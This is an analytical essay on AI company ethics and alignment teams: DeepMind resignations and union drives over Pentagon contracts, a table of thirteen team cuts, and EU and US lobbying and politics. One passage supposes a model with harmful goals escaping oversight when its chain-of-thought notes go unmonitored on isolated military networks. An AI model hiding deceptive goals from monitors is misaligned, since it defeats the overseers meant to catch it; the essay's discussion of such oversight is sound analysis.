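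In late April Google went further and agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others had signed similar deals. Critics feared that "lawful" would still allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal.

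One of them was Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years. Turner began campaigning in January over a present-day concern, Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration agencies, and moved on to the Pentagon when it pressured Anthropic. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to policy staff. Nobody had evaluated it by the time Google signed. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) recounts how Turner resigned and explained why in July.

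Turner had also sought help from Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who in 2020 had defended the company's handling of Gebru's paper. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he signed a legal brief backing Anthropic at Turner's urging. Turner concluded that Dean hadn't used his full influence to stop Google's own deal. Dean left in August, but there is no public evidence that the deal was the reason.

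Turner's objection was partly about alignment. Researchers often look for deception by reading a model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem. Turner expected the military to run Gemini on isolated computers, where Google's staff couldn't read those notes and nobody else was trained to do so. A model with harmful goals would then be poorly supervised while close to powerful weapons and officials. He was guessing about the technical setup, and the military could train its own monitors. Even so, his argument gives people worried about runaway AI a reason to oppose a contract that others opposed because of surveillance or civilian deaths.

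Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from DeepMind in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids and grew troubled by Google's contracts with the Israeli military. The day after the Pentagon deal was announced, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasted her with researchers who had quit over what he called "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". Liguori mainly objected to helping kill people now, but in her letter to colleagues she also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea", and many alignment researchers would agree.

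Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak both for military use of AI and "to develop artificial superintelligence safely in the future". He said that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its models and could see little of what happened to them, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which quotes the BBC report at length. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts consistently and requires them to comply with its AI principles. Turner acknowledged that an ethics review had led Google to stop bidding for a drone contract.

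### Was it an alliance?

For the three resignations over the same contract to count as an alliance, the people involved would have had to agree on demands and support one another's causes when their own weren't at stake. There is no sign that Turner and Liguori planned anything together. Neither spoke for a team, and Liguori wasn't on an ethics team. Liguori joined a union drive, while Turner mostly tried to persuade senior people in private, believing that a few hard-to-replace researchers could do more than a mass protest.

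The union campaign comes closer to an alliance because it has a shared list of demands. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition. Only union members voted, so the figure doesn't show what most staff wanted. Nolan reported that the members wanted to end military use of Google's AI by the United States and Israel, restore Google's old promise not to build weapons, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. An alignment researcher could use that last right to avoid working on a dangerous training run. The ethics body could also examine such a run if it had the authority and expertise.

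The two concerns haven't fully merged, however. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States seemed to worry more about human extinction than about war contracts, and thought the fear of extinction might start a separate union movement. Workers could end up in unions with the same structure but different priorities, and would then have to decide which demand to give up first when negotiating.

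Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on May 20 but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. On November 12 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. A union official said managers had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith. Ten days earlier, Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) had reported that the company was letting a third union, Prospect, recruit in its offices after a change in the law.

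Employees hadn't voted by the start of December. If more vote yes than no, the unions will represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people, depending on which report is right, but they may still be unable to bargain over weapons. When Google refused recognition in May, it described the request as one to negotiate "on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reported that managers now argue the law limits the unions to such subjects. Those are the core subjects of compulsory recognition in Britain, so staff could win the ballot and still need Google's consent to negotiate over a Pentagon contract.

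The campaign has already made progress on a change that would help both groups. Liguori published DeepMind's lifetime non-disparagement clause, and Steinhorn reported that Google was considering amending existing contracts as a result. Steinhorn's account relies heavily on union supporters, and Google hadn't completed the change. If it does, an ethicist who finds a biased model and an alignment researcher who finds a deceptive one will both be freer to speak after they leave.

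The staff also have leverage because DeepMind would struggle to replace them. Liguori said that companies couldn't withstand a strike by the people who maintain Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. A current DeepMind employee was less confident, telling the BBC that many motivated colleagues might leave and that people early in their careers could replace them.

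## Did companies set the two groups against each other?

Managers find it harder to ignore a protest that ethicists and alignment researchers make together, so managers could benefit from keeping the two groups at odds. Critics such as Lazar and Nelson have hinted at something like this since at least 2023. The accusation can be mild, that leaders preferred alignment work, or harsh, that they built it up to weaken the ethicists. The harsh version is harder to prove because it depends on what the leaders intended.

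### Four explanations for the cuts

If leaders favoured one group to weaken the other, the favoured group should gain posts, computing power or authority soon after the other loses them. The losses should fall on those who caused the most trouble, even in a year of high profits. A memo or testimony may also connect the decision to strengthen one group with the decision to cut the other.

A simpler possibility is that leaders kept whatever work helped their products. If so, we would expect cuts to come when a company is rushing to release something, and to fall on anyone whose job includes asking for delay, whether that person studies bias or superintelligence. We would also expect companies to keep a fairness tester who makes a camera work better or an alignment researcher who trains a chatbot to follow instructions, though both might have to move into a product group because those groups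 get the money.

Companies may also have laid off ethicists just because they needed to save money. If so, they would likely have laid off recruiters and marketing staff in the same months, usually after bad financial results, and eliminated the ethicists' posts instead of moving them to another team.

Finally, leaders may have responded to law and politics. If so, changes to the teams should follow a new law, a lawsuit or an election. Legally required work should survive, probably under lawyers or lobbyists, while work that powerful politicians dislike should shrink or be renamed.

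A single case can fit several of these explanations. Suppose a company closes a 30-person ethics team and hires 30 alignment researchers three months later. This could be favouritism, or, if the new staff work on RLHF, the company may simply have wanted a better chatbot. Favouritism is more likely if they study superintelligence, which brings in no customers, or if an executive admits to wanting the ethicists out of the way.

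### How well do the explanations fit?

The table covers 13 cuts and reorganisations. "The other group" means alignment staff when a team working on present harms lost out, and staff working on present harms when a long-term team lost out. An explanation is "documented" if a recording or document shows an executive explaining the decision to staff, and "inferred" if it rests on timing, circumstances or the accounts of people who left.

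| Company and date | Team and size | What the company said | The other group within a year | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | Ethical AI; both leaders left | An internal email; breaches of the code of conduct | No known gain | Products, inferred |
| Meta, Sept 2022 | Responsible Innovation; about 24 | Most staff would get other jobs at Meta | Few or no alignment staff | Costs, inferred |
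| Microsoft, Oct 2022–Mar 2023 | Ethics and Society; 30, then 7, then none | More of the work would move into product teams | Few or no alignment staff | Products, documented |
| Twitter, Nov 2022 | Machine-learning ethics; size unclear | Losses of over $4 million a day | No alignment team | Costs, perhaps politics, inferred |
| Amazon, Mar 2023 | Twitch's ethical-AI unit; size unclear | No immediate comment | Unclear | Costs, inferred |
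| Meta, Nov 2023 | Responsible AI; about 25 | Better able to meet future needs | No known gain | Products, inferred |
| OpenAI, Dec 2023 | Trust and safety; size unclear | Three new teams would divide the work | Superalignment closed in May 2024 | Unclear; favouritism possible |
| Google, Jan 2024 | Responsible Innovation; about 30 | Closer to existing product reviews | New alignment organisation in February | Unclear; favouritism possible |
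| OpenAI, May 2024 | Superalignment; about 25 | Closer ties to research teams | No known gain | Products, inferred |
| OpenAI, Oct 2024 | AGI Readiness; size unclear | Unclear | Model Behavior team absorbed in September 2025 | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Feb 2026 | Mission Alignment; 7 | Routine reorganisation | Head of ethics left in August | Unclear |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Preparedness; size unclear | Denies closing the team | Head of ethics left in August | Products or costs, inferred |
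| Google, Sept 2026 | DeepMind's responsibility unit; about 90 | Brings responsibility teams together | Alignment staff apparently stayed in DeepMind | Unclear |

Favouritism is a plausible explanation for two of the 13 cases. One is the end of OpenAI's trust-and-safety division. Its head, Dave Willner, left in July 2023, the month OpenAI announced Superalignment. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a summary of a report by The Information. Two of the three teams dealt mainly with risks from future models, so a critic could see the change as a shift from present risks to future ones.

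OpenAI's Safety Systems team took over the risks of current models. Five months later, OpenAI closed Superalignment, its long-term alignment team, after routinely refusing the team's requests for chips. If OpenAI's leaders had wanted to use alignment researchers against other staff, they would have had reason to treat those researchers better.

In the other case, Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team a few weeks before DeepMind set up a new alignment organisation. The timing is consistent with favouritism, but in April 2024 Google moved its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind too, which brought them closer to the company's most important models. Google's leaders would be unlikely to have done this if they had wanted alignment researchers to push the ethicists aside.

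Cost-cutting is a more plausible explanation for the cuts of late 2022 and early 2023 than for the later ones. Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to a report by Bove that also covered the loss of the ethical-AI unit at Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service. Saving money doesn't explain Google's dismissals in 2020 and 2021 or the end of Superalignment, because neither Google nor OpenAI was shrinking, and OpenAI offered the Superalignment team's members other jobs.

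The departures from OpenAI in the summer of 2026 are especially hard to explain as a victory for either side, because senior people left from both. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left less than a year after taking the job, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed her departure with those of Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems; Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led other safety teams. People leave for private reasons, so these four departures don't prove a policy.

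OpenAI was also making other cuts. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT, and the company had closed its video app, Sora, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A chief executive preparing to take the company public might see a separate risk team as another side quest, though OpenAI says the Preparedness team still exists.

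The table leaves out teams that kept their staff or grew, because they seldom make the news, and its one-year limit excludes slower changes. Meta and Microsoft both took up alignment in 2025, roughly two years after their cuts, so a critic could argue that alignment replaced ethics gradually. But the product explanation also predicts their move into alignment, because by then both companies wanted to build superintelligent systems and needed people who could control them.

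### What executives said, and what critics inferred

The best evidence of intent is still the recording of Microsoft's John Montgomery, who blamed pressure to move quickly. Members of the Ethics and Society team told Platformer that they generally tried to support product development, but that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as the race with competitors sped up. The Superalignment team could have made the same complaint about haste.

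Google employees described similar pressure in April 2023, saying the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune. Their accounts are stronger evidence of what staff saw than of what Google's leaders wanted.

Platformer suggested another motive: an ethics team writes down risks that a court might later force the company to disclose. Before the launch of Bing Image Creator, for example, Microsoft's team warned in a memo that probably few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work. If an artist sued, the memo would make it hard for Microsoft to say that nobody had foreseen the problem. An alignment team's report on a deceptive model could be just as awkward. But this motive is an inference, and Montgomery didn't mention it in the remarks Platformer published.

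The 2024 Interconnects essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* compares the turmoil at OpenAI with Google's dismissal of its ethicists. It argues that building the next generation of models may cost around $100 billion and that a company can raise that much only if it looks normal to investors, so safety researchers with unusual demands lose influence, whatever their bosses believe. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Google, which already had plenty of money in 2020. It also doesn't easily explain OpenAI's decisions to halt training in August and September 2026, which were expensive and came while the company was preparing to go public.

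None of these recordings, interviews and posts shows an executive encouraging the two groups to fight. Executives can still create a rivalry without meaning to, for example by requiring weapons tests before a launch but treating bias tests as optional. The bias testers may well blame the people running the weapons tests.

### Warnings of extinction and lobbying in Brussels

A related accusation is that executives talked about extinction in public while resisting rules on present harms in private. The main evidence is OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, which puts the strictest duties on systems it classes as "high risk". Perrigo (2023) reported on this lobbying in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests.

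Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. They worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems, which can write a poem or sort job applications, as high risk by default. That would have meant legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September the company sent officials a seven-page paper with more specific requests:

- It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although people could use it for high-risk purposes.
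- It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or pictures could pass for human work, and to rely on labelling instead.
- It wanted exceptions in education and employment, for example for drafting exam questions or job descriptions.
- It wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The last request could protect users, and a draft exam question that a teacher will check is less dangerous than an automated grade. But a badly worded job description can discourage women or older people from applying, so some of the exceptions did concern discrimination.

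OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, left out the disputed amendment, and gave developers of large models fewer duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo, "They got what they asked for." Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

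The lobbying shows that OpenAI resisted some rules on present harms, but not that it used warnings about extinction to do so. Its lobbying paper came eight months before Altman signed the statement on extinction. In the passages Perrigo quotes, OpenAI pointed to safeguards it already had, such as telling users they were dealing with an AI.

The two kinds of message came closer together in time in May 2023. That month Altman asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems and signed the extinction statement. He also told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but soon withdrew the threat. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained that companies asked politicians for regulation and boasted about their safety measures, then objected to proposals to make those measures a legal minimum.

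Alignment researchers can reply that many people who warned of catastrophe, including the signatories of the pause letter, really did want binding rules. Interconnects noted that in 2024 many prominent people in AI safety endorsed the final version of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Elon Musk supported it even though it could have covered his own AI company.

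OpenAI opposed the bill. If its leaders had been using warnings about extinction to distract legislators from bias, they would probably have welcomed a law about catastrophe, at least in public. Opposing rules on both kinds of harm looks more like an ordinary company's attempt to avoid costs and restrictions. A defender of the company could add that OpenAI preferred a federal law, which would be consistent with Altman's request to Congress.

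Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it ignored whether a company used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Ethics researchers also emphasise how people use a system and whom it affects. Google and Microsoft had similarly argued in Europe that the strictest duties should fall on companies that chose a high-risk use. An argument popular with ethics researchers can therefore help defeat a law that alignment researchers want, without anyone planning it.

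### Did politics change which group mattered?

By March 2025, some lawmakers who had shaped the AI Act feared that the EU would weaken its rules for general-purpose models. Meyer (2025) reported that they blamed lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump administration. Other governments had begun to redefine AI safety.

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. He said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech because his department was dealing with those through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Kyle also said that harm might come "from the models themselves" if people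 didn't supervise them properly, so the institute's work still covered the alignment researchers' main worry.

The institute no longer covered discrimination, but Kyle created a team there to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse. These crimes already hurt people, so he wasn't simply prioritizing future harms over present ones.

The government denied that much had changed. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, it said the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said its focus had been security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). But when the government launched the institute in November 2023, it promised to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society,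 was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, objected that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI that carried their own security risks.

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and it described diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accurate AI. One of its examples was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini had done in 2024. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to diversity and misinformation from a federal guide to AI risk and called for research on interpreting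 and controlling advanced models.

Alignment researchers kept more official support than ethicists did, but they lost some too. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Wired reported in March that new instructions for outside partners of the US AI Safety Institute omitted "AI safety" as well as "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". In June the government removed "safety" from the institute's name.

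The clearest change at companies is in the kinds of bias they discuss. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published one a month later. The order gave both companies a commercial reason to do so. But Meta had already said in April 2025, when it released its Llama 4 models, that leading language models tended to lean left and that it wanted to remove such bias from its own. The order came three months later, so it can't have caused Meta's statement. The 2024 election result could have influenced both the statement and the order.

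Tests for political bias use some of the same methods as tests for racial bias, so a company might keep the methods and the staff but change the groups it compares. An ethicist could then argue for a wider set of tests, or could find that nobody wants to pay for tests for anything except political bias.

The politics of 2025 can't explain most of the cuts in the table, because ten of the 13 came earlier. Two of the three later cuts affected OpenAI's long-term teams, and the third affected a DeepMind unit that studied both kinds of harm. If governments had led companies to favour alignment, the long-term teams would probably have done better.

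Britain's change may have had a less visible effect. Suppose a company's own staff find that a new model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group, and their manager isn't convinced. A similar finding from a government laboratory would help them make their case. If the laboratory no longer concentrates on bias, they have to persuade the manager without that help, while colleagues who test for weapons risks can still cite the government's results.

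### One central team or many small ones?

Companies have usually said that spreading a team's members across the company strengthens the team's work. Microsoft told Bove that it had tried to build responsible AI into its "engineering systems and processes", and that hundreds of employees worked on it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in August 2026 that the company's restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

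The argument is partly persuasive. The Next Web pointed out that colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget them, and that the team may know less about a model than the engineers who built it. Many computer-security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. OpenAI slowed its training in August, after reportedly splitting up Preparedness, which means someone there could still stop a model.

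When Superalignment closed, Axios reported critics' view that specialists lose resources and influence when they are scattered. The Next Web added that staff, journalists and regulators can hold a named team responsible for a bad judgement. If responsibility for it is split among several people in different departments, each can reasonably say it was someone else's job.

Spreading an ethics team's staff across the company can also be a step towards closing the team, as it was for Microsoft's Ethics and Society team. The seven people who remained after the first cut told Platformer that they were too few to carry out their plans.

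A company with 30 specialists and ten products could put three specialists in each product group. They would hear about new features early, but their promotions would depend on managers who want to launch, and perhaps nobody would notice that four products share a biased dataset. If all 30 stayed in a central team, they would be more likely to notice the shared dataset but might hear about a new feature too late to change it.

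The company could put two specialists in each product group and keep ten in a central team, which would compare findings, decide everyone's promotions and have the right to stop a launch. Each product group would lose a specialist, and managers would probably complain about outsiders interfering with their schedules. This arrangement would work equally well for people who test for bias and people who test for deception, and might give them more reason to talk to one another.

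Executives are least likely to give away the right to stop a launch, and they can take it back unless someone outside the company prevents them. Meta's plan to automate most of its risk reviews suggests that even a regulator's involvement offers limited protection.
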